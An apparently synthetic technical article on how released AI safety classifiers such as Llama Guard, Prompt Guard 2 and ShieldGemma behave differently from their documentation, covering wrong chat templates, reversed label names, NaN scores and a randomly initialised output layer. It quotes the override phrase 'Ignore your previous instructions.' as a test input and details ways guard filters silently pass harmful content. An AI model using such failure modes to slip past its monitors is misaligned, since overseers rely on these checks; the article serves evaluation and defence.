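# Mismatches between documented and actual behavior of released safety classifiers

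## What a released safety classifier contains and what its documents promise

A safety classifier, or guard model, is a machine-learning model that labels the text going into or coming out of an AI system as safe or unsafe. A company can use one to block harmful requests to its chatbot, harmful answers from it, or both. Other teams run guard models on stored conversations to select some for human review. Since 2023, Meta, Google, Mistral AI and others have released guard models for anyone to download, along with documents that describe how to run them and how well they perform. In some cases, the downloaded files behaved differently from those descriptions.

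Judging a request and judging an answer are separate tasks. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes Meta's first guard model, which was trained for both and switches between them when a few words of its instructions are changed. According to Meta's card for the later Llama Guard 4, which NVIDIA reproduces on its site, filtering requests stops harm earliest, while filtering answers gives the chatbot a chance to handle a bad request well. In some of Meta's internal tests, filtering requests reduced violations more than filtering answers did, but it also made the whole system refuse more often.

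### Three ways of giving a verdict

A neural network puts out numbers, and something has to turn the numbers into a verdict.

Prompt Guard 2 looks up the names of its verdicts in a table. It is a pair of small Meta models, with 22 and 86 million parameters, that detect attempts to hijack a language model, either through instructions hidden in outside text (prompt injection) or through prompts written to override its safety training (jailbreaks). Each ends in a classification head, a final layer with one output per class. The sample code on Meta's model card, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, runs a text through the network, gets two raw scores and looks up the position of the higher one (0 or 1) in the label mapping, a small table in the configuration file. The card shows that the input "Ignore your previous instructions." prints MALICIOUS. The weights determine which position scores higher, but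 the name comes from the mapping, so swapping the two names would reverse every printed verdict without changing the network.

A head can have more than two outputs. Iris Content Guard, a November 2026 model from Reflection, returns 14 scores between 0 and 1, one per category of harm. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) count an item as flagged when any score reaches 0.5.

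Llama Guard is a language model that writes its verdict as text. Its prompt contains a numbered list of forbidden categories, an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant, the conversation, and the required form of the answer. The model then generates "safe", or "unsafe" followed by a line of category codes. In the Llama Guard 4 sample code, a question about making a bomb produces "unsafe" and "S9", the code for indiscriminate weapons. Inan and colleagues chose verdict words that are each a single token (the unit of text a language model handles), so the probability of "unsafe" as the first token serves as a numerical score.

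ShieldGemma, from Google, is also a language model, but nobody needs to let it write anything. The prompt states one safety principle, asks whether a text violates it, and demands an answer that starts with "Yes" or "No". The code then compares how likely the model makes those two words. Google's ShieldGemma team, in *ShieldGemma* (2024), give the formula:

score = (e^(LL(Yes)/T) + α) / (e^(LL(Yes)/T) + e^(LL(No)/T) + 2α)

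LL is the log likelihood of the word. Raising the temperature T reduces the difference between the two words, and raising α moves the score towards one half. The team's published results use T = 1 and α = 0, so the score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". Suppose the model gives "Yes" 3%, "No" 1% and everything else 96%. The score is 0.75, which looks like a fairly confident finding of harm even though the model was about to write something else. With α at 0.1, the same case scores 0.54. The sample code in Google's *shieldgemma-2b* card prints 0.731, which corresponds to a gap of exactly one between the two raw scores. Mistral AI used a similar method in 2026 for Shieldstral, a small guard model that returns a yes/no probability from a single pass through the network.

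### The parts of a release

Most of these models are hosted on Hugging Face, which also maintains Transformers, a widely used library for running them. A typical release has seven parts.

| Part | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Weights | The scores the network computes from a given input |
| Configuration | The shape of the network, and the label mapping |
| Tokenizer | How text breaks up into tokens |
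| Chat template | The exact text and markers that go around a conversation |
| Sample code | How the other files fit together, and how scores become a verdict |
| Model card | What users expect: purpose, limits, instructions, measured performance |
| Paper | The same, with the experiments behind the figures |

The first five are the artifact, the files that determine what happens when somebody runs the model. The card and the paper don't affect how the software runs.

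Nothing ensures that these files agree. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) describes the configuration file as a mandatory "structural blueprint", separate from the large binary files that hold the weights. Hugging Face's *Configuration* page says that loading the configuration file does not load the weights. So a publisher can upload correct weights with a wrong label mapping in the configuration file, and the code will still run.

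Guard models that are built on language models depend on the right chat template. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* guide compares two chat models that share a base model but expect different markers around a user's message, and says performance would be "drastically worse" with the wrong markers. Adding a start marker that the template already contains also hurts performance. An older Hugging Face post, *Chat Templates*, warns that a format other than the training format usually causes "severe, silent performance degradation". This is harder to notice in a guard model, which may go on answering "safe", than in a chatbot, which tends to produce odd prose.

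A classifier's behavior also depends on things outside its repository. The setup instructions on Meta's Llama Guard 4 card call for a preview build of the Transformers library, and Mistral AI's *Shieldstral 1.0* card requires version 0.26.0 or later of vLLM, a program for serving models. The download date can also matter, because the Transformers loading function fetches the current main branch unless the user names a revision (one fixed version of the repository). The same script can therefore load different files in March and in June.

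*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found a card for 498 of them, though only 75.2% included safety-specific fields. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 people who publish language models and 95 who build on them, asking each to pick their top three worries about reuse. The users' most common choice was "model performance not matching claims", picked by 42.1% of them and by 32.0% of the publishers. One user wrote that "many models did not match the performance that the official docs claimed". The survey covers language models in general, and only about one in twenty of the invited users answered, so it is better evidence that the complaint is familiar than of how often it is justified.

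The survey suggests that one reason for trouble is that publishers and users expect the same facts in different places. 67.5% of publishers record training settings in the README file, while 42.0% of users expect them in a configuration file. Only 22.0% of publishers said they fully document more than 80% of their models.

### Recall, false positives and the threshold

Most performance claims rest on two rates. Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags.

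If a classifier with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5% screens 1,000 prompts, 100 of them harmful, it flags 80 of the harmful prompts and 45 of the 900 harmless ones. Precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, is 80 / 125 = 0.64. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, or 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80) = 0.71.

Now keep the classifier and change the mix of prompts.

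| Harmful share of 10,000 prompts | Hits | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 250 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 0.14 | 0.24 |

Recall and the false positive rate are the same in every row. When harmful prompts make up 1% of traffic, which is probably closer to ordinary use than the other two rows, six of every seven flags are false alarms. F1 therefore depends partly on the share of harmful prompts in the test set, and a user who measures 0.24 where the card lists 0.86 may not have found a fault in the classifier.

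Both rates depend on the threshold, the score above which an item is flagged. Lowering it raises recall and the false positive rate, and each setting gives one pair of rates, called an operating point. Two classifiers can perform similarly at one setting and very differently at another. In Ovalle and colleagues' tests on harmful requests, Iris Content Guard had an F1 of 88.8% at its default threshold, and the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had 88.5% using its written verdicts. When the researchers set each model's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of safe requests, Iris caught 78.6% of the harmful ones and DeepSeek 46.6%. They attribute the difference to the scores of reasoning models, which cluster near 0 or 1 and leave few intermediate scores for a threshold to separate.

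Some publishers avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the area under a curve that covers all thresholds. The common version, AUC, equals the chance that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one. A small difference in AUC can accompany a large difference in recall at a given false positive rate. On Meta's English benchmark, the first Prompt Guard had an AUC of 0.987 and the larger Prompt Guard 2 model has 0.998, but recall at a 1% false positive rate rose from 21.2% to 97.5%.

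### What the documents claim

These cards and papers contain five kinds of statements that a user can check: what the labels mean, how to format the input, what the model covers, how well it performs, and which threshold to use.

A label's meaning can differ from what its name suggests. Meta defines "malicious" in Prompt Guard 2 as an explicit attempt to override earlier instructions, whether or not the prompt is harmful. A plain request for bomb-making instructions is therefore benign under this definition, and a tester who counts it as a miss has misread the model card. Category codes also change between versions. Category 3 is criminal planning in the example prompt of the first Llama Guard paper, but S3 is sex-related crimes in Llama Guard 4.

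Documented input requirements range from no set format to a fully prescribed prompt. Prompt Guard 2 takes a bare string, and Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* page states that it needs no particular prompt structure. For Llama Guard 4, Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* page prescribes the whole prompt, which must omit the assistant's reply when the model judges the user and include both sides when it judges the assistant. Google's card for ShieldGemma requires a set pattern "for optimal performance" and words each principle differently for requests and answers. Shieldstral expects three marked fields for the instruction, the question and the content.

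The documents also state which languages, kinds of harm and input lengths a classifier covers. ShieldGemma's card lists English and four types of harm. Prompt Guard 2 handles 512 tokens at a time, and Meta tells users to split longer inputs and scan the pieces. Such claims can be read too broadly. Llama Guard 4's card reports an average score over seven languages other than English, but for prompts with images, its format page calls for English text and leaves developers to test other languages themselves.

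Performance claims are the hardest for outsiders to check, because publishers often measure performance on data they have not shared. Meta tested Prompt Guard 2 on a private benchmark and Llama Guard 4 on an in-house test set. Even if outside researchers find that either model does worse on other data, Meta's figures could still be correct.

The documents are least complete on thresholds. Ovalle and colleagues give one, 0.5, and advise teams to treat it as a starting point and choose their own using a labeled sample of their own conversations. Meta's text for the first Llama Guard mentions "applying a desired threshold to the probability scores" but gives no number. On the model's discussion page, in *How to get the probability score from Llama-Guard*, a user, ctdfuji, asked for code to produce the score. Google reports "optimal F1" for ShieldGemma, which is the F1 at the threshold that works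 best on the test data, but does not give that threshold. The 0.5 in Mozilla.ai's *ShieldGemma* page is the default of Mozilla.ai's own software for running guard models, not a recommendation from Google. Prompt Guard 2 has two classes, so picking the higher score, as the sample code does, amounts to a threshold of 0.5. The card's 97.5% recall, however, was measured at the threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts on Meta's benchmark. The card does not give that threshold, so someone who copies the sample code cannot tell how far their threshold is from the one used for the advertised recall.

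### Mismatch and weakness

A mismatch is a documented statement that is false of the artifact when somebody uses the artifact as documented.

Poor performance alone is not a mismatch between documented and actual behavior. Meta reports 69% recall for Llama Guard 4 on English text, with a false positive rate of 11% and an F1 of 61%, in the model card that NVIDIA reproduces. The other three rows of that table, for other languages and for images, show recall between 41% and 61%. A filter that misses about three in ten harmful answers may be a bad choice for a given product, but Meta published the figure. It would be a mismatch if Meta had promised 90% and the same test had produced 69%. Prompt Guard 2 has a possible mismatch in its sample code, which should print MALICIOUS. Mozilla.ai's *Prompt Guard 2* page reports that the label mapping in Meta's repositories holds only the placeholders LABEL_0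 and LABEL_1. If so, the code cannot print that word, however good the weights are.

The definition also excludes omissions and misuse. Google does not name a threshold for ShieldGemma, which makes the published F1 hard to reproduce, but this omission is not a false statement. If someone feeds Prompt Guard 2 a 2,000-token document in one piece and it misses an attack near the end, the miss is not a mismatch, because Meta advised against using the model that way.

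Most of the arguments about the definition concern the phrase "as documented", because a release seldom has a single document. The model card, the paper, the sample code and the chat template can each contain a version of the prompt. Where two versions differ, a user who follows one departs from the other, and only testing the model can show whether the difference matters.

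## 2023 to 2024: Input formats that differed from the published instructions

In April 2024, a user ran the published example for Llama Guard 2, Meta's second guard model, and the model labeled a harmless exchange S1, violent crimes. The fault was in the input text, not the weights. Most early problems with guard models came from incorrect input text or from people looking for the verdict in the wrong part of the output.

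### From a conversation to a prompt

Chat software stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role ("user" or "assistant") and content. A language model reads a single sequence of tokens, so the software must first convert the list to text. Hugging Face does this with a chat template, a script that publishers ship with the tokenizer.

For an ordinary chatbot, the template mostly puts markers around the messages. For a guard model it writes a whole assignment around them. The page Meta's *Llama Guard 2* sets out the text in this order:

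1. A marker for the start of the text, and another that opens an instruction.
2. The task, which is to check for unsafe content in the messages of one role, either "User" or "Agent".
3. The list of unsafe categories, by default eleven, from S1 (violent crimes) to S11 (sexual content).
4. The conversation, with the speaker's name before each message.
5. A closing instruction to assess only the last message from the chosen role, with "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and any category codes on the second.
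6. A marker that closes the instruction. The model writes its verdict after it.

Suppose a user asks how to rob a bank and the assistant declines. The correct verdict is "unsafe" if the template fills in "User" at steps 2 and 5, and "safe" if it fills in "Agent". A wrong role name therefore makes the classifier judge the wrong speaker, even if its verdict on that speaker is correct. The names are easy to confuse because chat software uses "user" and "assistant" where Llama Guard uses "User" and "Agent". On the page for some later Llama Guard models, Meta warns that the capitalization also differs from that of Llama 3.1, the chat model they accompany.

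The guard was trained to give a verdict after prompts that end with a particular instruction. Without that instruction, "safe" and "unsafe" are less likely to be the next words, and the model may answer the user or judge an earlier message instead. Hugging Face describes a similar failure in chatbots, which may continue the user's message if the prompt lacks the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

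The start marker can be duplicated even when the template is correct. The template writes one into the text, and some tokenizers add another by default, so a programmer who builds the text first and tokenizes it in a separate step can end up with two. To avoid this, Hugging Face recommends either doing both steps in one call or switching off the tokenizer's additions. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unread or Unenforced* that the extra marker moves every later token along by one place, so code that reads a score at a fixed position reads the wrong token. Neither source reports how often a duplicate marker changes a verdict.

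Formats also change between versions. Meta's prompt format for Llama Guard 2 begins with a different start marker from the one for the first Llama Guard, so a prompt saved as plain text for the older model is wrong for the newer one from the first token.

### The Llama Guard 2 example

MarktHart, in *Given example code results in S1*, reported the fault on the model's discussion page and asked whether the code or the model was broken. Meta's staff reproduced the fault and traced it to how the Hugging Face example built the input prompt. They confirmed that their own reference code, in a separate repository called llama-recipes, worked as expected, so the model's weights were not the cause.

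On 19 April, pcuenq proposed a correction titled "Update chat template" (*template-format*), and a colleague merged it the same day. The change replaced a single line, but Hugging Face repositories of that period usually kept the whole template as one line in the tokenizer's configuration file, so the edit could have been of any size. Neither thread includes an explanation of what was wrong with the old text.

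This mismatch is very clear, since the user ran the published code and the publisher agreed that the result was wrong. It was also fairly lucky that the error was a conspicuous one, a harmless exchange labeled as violent crime, because a wrong "safe" label would have been much easier to miss.

MarktHart also reported that the same example gave the correct answer, "safe", in float16, a 16-bit number format, but nobody in the thread followed this up. The failing run presumably used bfloat16, which appears in the sample code for Llama Guard 3. Bfloat16 also uses 16 bits, but it covers a wider range of numbers with less precision. The rounding differences between the two formats are small and should not change a confident verdict. The change therefore suggests that the faulty prompt had left "safe" and "unsafe" almost equally likely, though nobody printed the probabilities.

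Someone later printed the probabilities in the thread that ctdfuji had opened about probability scores. For a harmless question about how to kill a process in Linux, Llama Guard 2 gave "safe" a probability of 0.9998, which rounding would hardly change. The float16 result is a practical problem because anyone who tried the faulty example in that format would have seen the right answer and concluded that the release worked.

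### Categories of the user's own

According to Meta's format page, users can replace the default categories with their own, giving either a description alone or a description with a few examples. In *Llama Guard 2 with custom categories not producing good outputs*, celmore25 tried this with two categories, politics and competitors of the bank JP Morgan. In the test conversation, a customer asks about savings rates, is offered 0.5%, and then asks about doing the same with Goldman Sachs. The prompt followed Meta's format almost word for word, but Llama Guard 2 kept returning "safe".

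Meta's reply was unusually informative. The developers had used synthetic training data to help the model adapt to the category lists of other content moderation datasets, but for categories far from ordinary moderation, such as this one, its ability to generalize "could still be limited". Users of the first Llama Guard had raised a similar problem. Meta also gave the probability of "unsafe" for the original prompt and for two fuller ones:

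| Prompt | Probability of "unsafe" |
|---|---|
| celmore25's original | 0.020 |
| Category spelled out, with Goldman Sachs named as a competitor | 0.148 |
| Context added, stating that the conversation engages with a competitor | 0.202 |

As the complaint said, the categories did not change the verdict. They did raise the score tenfold, although it stayed well below one half. The last row is discouraging because the added context nearly gave the model the answer.

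Meta suggested further training on the user's own categories, or a different threshold. A threshold of 0.1 would catch both of the fuller prompts. But nobody reported the scores of harmless banking questions under the same categories, so there is no way to tell how many of them that threshold would also flag.

This looks more like a weakness than a mismatch. Meta had correctly documented that users can change the categories and had not promised that every category would work, but someone who read only the format page would have expected more. According to the later model card for Meta's *Llama Guard 3 1B*, users can pass their own categories to the template function or leave out some of the defaults. This prevents formatting mistakes in hand-built prompts but doesn't by itself make the model better at unfamiliar categories.

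### The 210 toxic responses

Another result involving custom categories remains unexplained. In *Realistic Evaluation of Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Luong, Le and colleagues (2024) collected 2,546 prompts from real conversations with chatbots and measured how toxic various models' answers were. They mainly used Perspective API, a Google service that scores text for insults, profanity, threats and other kinds of toxicity. They also tried Llama Guard to avoid depending on one tool.

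The researchers selected the 210 responses with at least one Perspective score above 0.9 and expected Llama Guard to agree about nearly all of them. It flagged 49, or 23%. When they rewrote its categories to match Perspective's definitions, it flagged 68, or 32%. They reviewed the results by hand, found Llama Guard's verdicts questionable, and wrote to its developers to check their setup. The paper reports no answer, so the cause is unresolved.

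Differing definitions may explain part of the gap, since an answer full of swear words can be extremely toxic by Perspective's measure and break none of a guard model's default rules. But the rewritten categories should have removed most of that difference, and they gained only 19 responses. Meta's reply to celmore25 suggests this may be because the model did not take up the new definitions. A badly built prompt could also have produced the same numbers, and readers can't rule that out because the paper's account of the experiment does not include the prompt.

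The 49 of 210 is a rate of agreement between two programs, not a measurement of recall, because Perspective chose the responses and the paper doesn't report how many of them the human reviewers considered unsafe. The rate is low enough to justify the question that Luong and colleagues sent to the developers, but it is too little evidence to answer it.

### ShieldGemma's late instructions

An early version of Google's *ShieldGemma model card* gives instructions for assembling the prompt by hand. The prescribed pattern has a line of three equals signs before the closing question, but the sample code on the same page omits it. The code also calls the softmax function without importing it, so it stops with an error if copied unchanged. The missing import is less worrying because users find out about it at once.

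Rocketknight1, in *Add chat template*, supplied a template in a pull request (a proposed change to a repository). It takes the safety principle as a separate argument and builds the prompt for a question alone or for a question with its answer. The instructions for using it reached the README in a later pull request, Rocketknight1's *Add chat templates to README*. Users also had to ask for the principles themselves. AmenRa, in *Policy rules definition*, pointed out that the card and the technical report gave only the rule on hate speech, and Google then added the others. (The sample code did contain one for harassment.)

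ShieldGemma's hate speech rule exists in two versions. The example prompt has a short one, and the table of guidelines has a much longer one that allows positive references to protected groups. Google warns that ShieldGemma is "highly sensitive" to how the user describes a principle, but the model card does not make clear which wording produced the published scores.

The order of the parts differs as well. The training prompts printed in *ShieldGemma* put the principle before the chatbot's response. Google's *Model Page* lists the response first, as does the template in Ollama, a program for running models locally. A user who follows the order on Google's page therefore departs from the format that Google trained on. None of these documents reports how this affects the classifier's performance.

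The early card described the input as containing "a set of policies", so a reader could reasonably include all four. gaussfer did that and reported in *Check for all the policies at once* that it "doesn't work", although ShieldGemma handled single policies very well. Google replied that the longer context can significantly degrade performance and that users should check one policy at a time.

The wording of the training prompts seems a better explanation than length, since the four principles total about 200 words and Google trained the model on sequences of up to 8,000 tokens. The training prompts printed in *ShieldGemma* contain a single principle and end by asking whether the text violates "the above principle". That question is unclear when four principles precede it, and the model was probably not trained on such prompts. To get an overall verdict, Google's team scored each type of harm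 separately and took the highest score. Users who copy this method need to run the model four times per message, and each run is another chance of a false alarm.

Some of the early faults remain in a September 2026 copy of the card for the 9-billion-parameter version, Hugging Face's *shieldgemma 9b*. The card has the template instructions with working code, but the older sample above them still lacks its import. A generic snippet for text-generation models at the top of the page sends the model the question "Who are you?" with no safety principle and has it write up to 40 tokens. Google did not document this as a way to use the model as a safety classifier.

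### Where the verdict appears

Someone who wants a score needs a correct prompt and also has to take the score from the right token of the answer, since guard models put the verdict in different places.

| Guard model | What it writes before the verdict | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | Nothing | "safe" or "unsafe" |
| Llama Guard 3 | Two newlines | "safe" or "unsafe" |
| WildGuard | "Harmful request:" | "yes" or "no" |

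For Llama Guard 2, reading the verdict from the first output token works. In ctdfuji's thread, the model's first token for a reply that told an unhappy person to "get wasted" was "unsafe", with a probability of 0.9747. Meta's text for Llama Guard 3, which appears on Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* page, gives the same instruction to use the first token's probability as the score for "unsafe". But LuisVasquezBSC showed in *Tutorial* that with the model card's code, Llama Guard 3's output begins with two newlines, so anyone who follows the instruction literally gets the probability of the newlines. A small fix is to add the two newlines to the end of the prompt, as LuisVasquezBSC does, so that the verdict comes first.

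Users' own code also adds errors. The last snippet in ctdfuji's thread looks up "unsafe" as token 39527, but an earlier printout in the same thread shows it as 39257. Because two digits are swapped, the snippet reports the probability of an unrelated token, which will be close to zero however harmful the conversation is.

WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), ships with no chat template. The sample code in AI2's *Model Card for WildGuard* instead gives the whole prompt as text, including the start marker, and stops the tokenizer from adding its own tokens. The model answers on three lines, which state whether the request is harmful, whether the response is a refusal, and whether the response is harmful. The card includes an example of this output, so a tester who checked it would know not to take the first token as the verdict.

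A missing chat template used to be riskier than it is now. According to Hugging Face's *Templates for Chat Models*, older versions of the Transformers library gave a model without a template the default for its class. In those versions, calling the template function on WildGuard would have produced an ordinary chat prompt with none of WildGuard's instructions. According to a reply in the forum thread *Chat_template is not set & throwing error*, the defaults "led to various issues" and publishers now have to add a template explicitly. If they don't, the user gets an error instead of a plausible answer to the wrong prompt.

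Zhang and colleagues ran into the position problem in their own experiment. They gave Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones on matching topics, and read the verdicts from the token probabilities without generating any text. When they read at the first position, which was the wrong one, they got a block rate of zero and no error message for a guard that in fact "blocks almost everything". Their final figures for undisguised prompts work out to Llama Guard 3 flagging 98 of the 100 harmful prompts and WildGuard flagging 99.

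Zhang and colleagues check for this error by adding the probabilities of the two verdict words and averaging the sum over the whole run. Comparing the two words would miss the error, because one always scores higher, however unlikely both are. The sum is close to 1 at the right position, where the two words hold nearly all the probability, but close to 0 at WildGuard's first token, where nearly all of it belongs to the words "Harmful request". They treat any average far from 1 as a fault in the format and do not report it as a finding about the guard.

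The same sum also reveals some subtler mistakes. Tokenizers often have separate entries for a word with and without a space in front, and choosing the wrong one leaves almost no probability on the labels. The swapped digits in ctdfuji's thread would also show up if the test included a conversation that the guard classifies as unsafe.

Software that reads the written answer needs a safeguard for when it cannot find the verdict on the request. Mozilla.ai's code marks the input as unsafe in that case, according to the company's *WildGuard* page.

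Neither safeguard would have caught the Llama Guard 2 fault of April 2024. The model wrote a properly formed verdict with a valid category code, and the two label words together presumably held nearly all the probability. MarktHart noticed the fault because the right answer was obvious to a human reader, and Meta located it by running its own reference code.

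## 2025: Wrong label names and missing weights

Even with a correct prompt, a guard model gives wrong verdicts if its configuration file misnames the outputs or if part of the network fails to load. Users have reported signs of both faults in released models. In each case the code still returned a score, so a filter built on it would have kept using bad verdicts.

### How software reads a label mapping

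Suppose a classifier with two outputs gives a raw score of −4 at position 0 and 4 at position 1. Hugging Face's pipeline function, which runs the tokenizer, the network and the label lookup in one call, converts these scores into probabilities of 0.0003 and 0.9997. By default, it returns only the higher probability and the name that the label mapping gives to that position, so the user doesn't see the position.

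Label names usually play no part in training. Each training example has a number, and the network learns to raise the score at that position. If the training data used 1 for attacks, position 1 holds the attack score even if the configuration file gives it another name. The Transformers library fills in LABEL_0 and LABEL_1 if the publisher supplies no names. It has nothing to check supplied names against, so it uses them even if they are in the wrong order.

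Reversing the label names makes a working classifier perform worse than random guessing. A classifier with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5% would flag 20% of harmful prompts and 95% of harmless ones if its two label names were swapped.

### Arch-Guard

Arch-Guard is a jailbreak detector from Katanemo. In *false positive*, telelvis reports that the detector labeled an ordinary customer-service request, "can you connect me with customer support representative?", as INJECTION with a score of 0.9997.

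Katanemo replied that the model was "actually classifying the prompt as benign", apologized for the confusing labels, and promised to update them. It also said that users could get the benign score by subtracting the jailbreak score from 1. But if 0.9997 is the jailbreak score, the benign score is 0.0003 and the model rated the request as almost certainly an attack, which contradicts Katanemo's claim that it classified the prompt as benign.

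The label names were probably reversed, which fits both Katanemo's conclusion and its promise to change the labels. In that case, the printed 0.9997 was the benign score under the wrong name, and the jailbreak score was the 0.0003 that the pipeline didn't print. This assumes that the model has only two classes. It's also possible that the names were right, the model produced a false positive, and Katanemo misread the output. Running one obvious attack would have shown which explanation was correct, but the thread contains only the customer-service request.

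The thread doesn't show that Katanemo corrected the names, either. It ends with "Updated!", but that was a reply to telelvis's later request for the license file.

### Prompt Guard 2's placeholder names

Prompt Guard 2, Meta's detector for prompt attacks, may return different label names from those Meta documents. A comment in Meta's sample code gives the output as MALICIOUS, but Mozilla.ai's *Prompt Guard 2* page lists only the placeholders LABEL_0 and LABEL_1, with position 1 as the malicious class.

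Meta keeps the configuration files behind a license form, so the public evidence comes from people who have loaded the models. dtx's *Llama Prompt Guard Models*, the documentation for a tool that tests AI systems by attacking them, supports Mozilla.ai's account. It includes a result in which the model gave LABEL_0 a score of 0.9981. The tool's test counts an attack as detected only if LABEL_1 scores above 0.8. Only 6.0% of plain attacks got through by that count, so LABEL_1 must be the malicious class.

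So the sample code, run as published, should print LABEL_1. Someone who runs it and looks at the screen will be puzzled for a minute and lose nothing. The danger is to a developer who trusts the comment and writes a filter around the word. Assuming that the model itself judges both inputs correctly, four plausible filters would behave like this:

| Rule in the filter | "Ignore your previous instructions." | A harmless question |
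|---|---|---|
| Block if the name is MALICIOUS | Passes | Passes |
| Block unless the name is BENIGN | Blocked | Blocked |
| Block if the name is LABEL_1 | Blocked | Passes |
| Block if position 1 scores higher | Blocked | Passes |

Users would complain about the filter in the second row on its first day. The filter in the first row never blocks anything, so if 1% of traffic consists of attacks, it classifies 99% of messages correctly. Users would have no reason to complain about it, and a log with no blocked messages looks much like a log from a week with few attacks.

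Neither Mozilla.ai nor dtx reports a product that failed this way, and both wrote code that avoids the problem. dtx's rule also has the advantage of counting a missing LABEL_1 as a failure to detect the attack. If the label name were wrong, the test results would show every attack succeeding, and somebody would surely investigate.

Correcting the label names now would break some existing code. If Meta replaced LABEL_1 with MALICIOUS, any filter that checks for LABEL_1 and isn't pinned to a revision would stop blocking once it loaded the new configuration. Code that swaps Arch-Guard's names would have the same problem if Katanemo corrected them. Code that reads the label's position instead of its name would keep working, as long as the weights stayed the same.

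### ShieldGemma 2's unlabeled scores

ShieldGemma 2 is a 4-billion-parameter image classifier that Google built on its general-purpose model Gemma 3. The *ShieldGemma 2 model card* lists three default policies, against sexually explicit, dangerous and violent images. For each policy, the software compares the probabilities of "Yes" (the image violates the policy) and "No", as with the original ShieldGemma. The output is a grid of numbers with one unlabeled row per policy and two unlabeled columns.

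The first fault stopped the model card's code from running. At the launch in March 2025, that code imported a class called ShieldGemmaForImageClassification from Transformers. In *ImportError*, feabries reported installing the version that the card called for and finding no such class. ShieldGemma's technical lead explained that Google had meant to release the model and the library code together, but the code was still under review. Another user installed the unreviewed code and got the same error, because the card also had the class name wrong. The correct name is ShieldGemma2ForImageClassification, which Google's *shieldgemma-2-4b-it / README.md* now uses.

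The next problem produced output that a program could easily mishandle. cuiyi0326, in *how do i interpret the results*, ran the three default policies and got "not a number" in both columns for two of them. A reply gave results from a newer version of Transformers, with valid scores throughout:

| Row | "Yes" | "No" |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.054 | 0.946 |
| Second | 0.365 | 0.635 |
| Third | 0.00000002 | 1.000 |

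Google later wrote that a since-fixed bug in an older version of the library most likely caused the invalid scores, and advised upgrading. The newer results support this explanation. In Python, the comparison `score > 0.5` is false when the score is NaN (not a number), so a filter that blocked images based on that comparison would have let through every image with an invalid score without raising an error.

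It was also unclear which category each row in the valid results represented. The person who posted them read the rows as pornographic, dangerous and violent, the order on Google's card. Someone else thought the order was dangerous, sexual and violent, and guessed that trying an image of each kind was "the only way to find out". The score of 0.365 is for danger under the first reading and for sexual content under the second. Google replied in the thread but didn't say which reading is right.

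The documentation of the column order contradicts itself. A comment in the library's source code, Hugging Face's *modeling shieldgemma2* (2025), correctly lists "Yes", which means a violation, as the first column and "No" as the second. But the same comment gives column 1 as the one to use for only the probability of a violation. Python counts from zero, so column 1 is the "No" column.

Applying this advice to the results above gives violation scores of 0.946, 0.635 and 1.000. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 would block the image under all three policies, although the model answered "No" each time. It would also pass an image that the model classified as violent with high confidence. Arch-Guard's likely fault is the same reversal. Here, one wrong digit in a comment causes it, and the mismatch is clear because the code just below the comment shows which column is which. A copy of the file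 from May 2026 still contains the error.

### A verdict from random numbers

In the most serious report about ShieldGemma 2, *Unexpected Warning When Loading google/shieldgemma-2-4b-it & Low Accuracy on Custom Dataset*, the user Haulyn5 ran the README's code with no change except an access token. Transformers (version 4.56.2) warned that one set of weights, model.lm_head.weight, was missing from the download and "newly initialized". Accuracy on Haulyn5's own images was about 50%.

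Google's published figures are far better. On its internal test, ShieldGemma 2 had an F1 of 88.6% for sexual content, 93.7% for dangerous content and 85.0% for violence. The card's precision, recall and share of harmful images imply an accuracy of 90% to 92% for each policy. Haulyn5's images were different and may have been harder, and the thread doesn't give the share of harmful ones. However, random guessing would average 50% accuracy on any set of images.

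The name in the warning makes a coin seem a fair comparison. The lm_head is a language model's last layer. Everything before it turns the image and the prompt into a list of numbers, h, and the lm_head holds a matching list of weights, w, for every token the model can write. A token's raw score is the product w · h. ShieldGemma 2 uses two of these scores:

P(Yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w_Yes − w_No) · h))

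If w_Yes and w_No are random, P(Yes) depends on how h lines up with a random direction. Even if the rest of the network recognized a violent image, the verdict would still be noise. A chatbot with the same fault would write gibberish, and its users would notice at once. But ShieldGemma 2's code compares only two tokens, so it always returns a well-formed pair of probabilities.

A random layer should have two other visible effects. The library draws new random values each time it loads the model, so the same image can get a different verdict after a restart. Within one session, different images may get very similar scores, because they all come with the same policy text, so much of h may be the same.

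Users have reported both problems in other threads on the discussion list for Google's *shieldgemma-2-4b-it* page. About two months before Haulyn5's thread, tathagat10 opened "Model is generating the same output but different images". About six months after Haulyn5's, hmeisheri opened "ShieldGemma-2: Non-Reproducible Outputs Bug & Fix". A random output layer would explain both complaints, but other faults could too. For example, outputs would also be identical if a user's code kept sending the same image. The later thread suggests that users were still having trouble well after Google had replied to Haulyn5.

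### Google's reply

Google told Haulyn5 that the warning was "generally expected" when someone loads a language model into a class made for another task. Google said the "definitive fix" was to fine-tune the model on the custom dataset, which would train the randomly initialized layer to produce the right labels.

This is poor advice. The same reply says that the flagged weights are the language model's output layer and that ShieldGemma 2 answers with a "Yes" or "No" token, which together mean that the layer producing the verdict was random. Google's card presents the model as ready to use and says it is designed to "predict the probability that the next token would be Yes or No". It does not tell users to train the model first. Fine-tuning might well produce a working classifier, but users would have to train it on their own labeled images, and Google's published scores would not apply to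 it.

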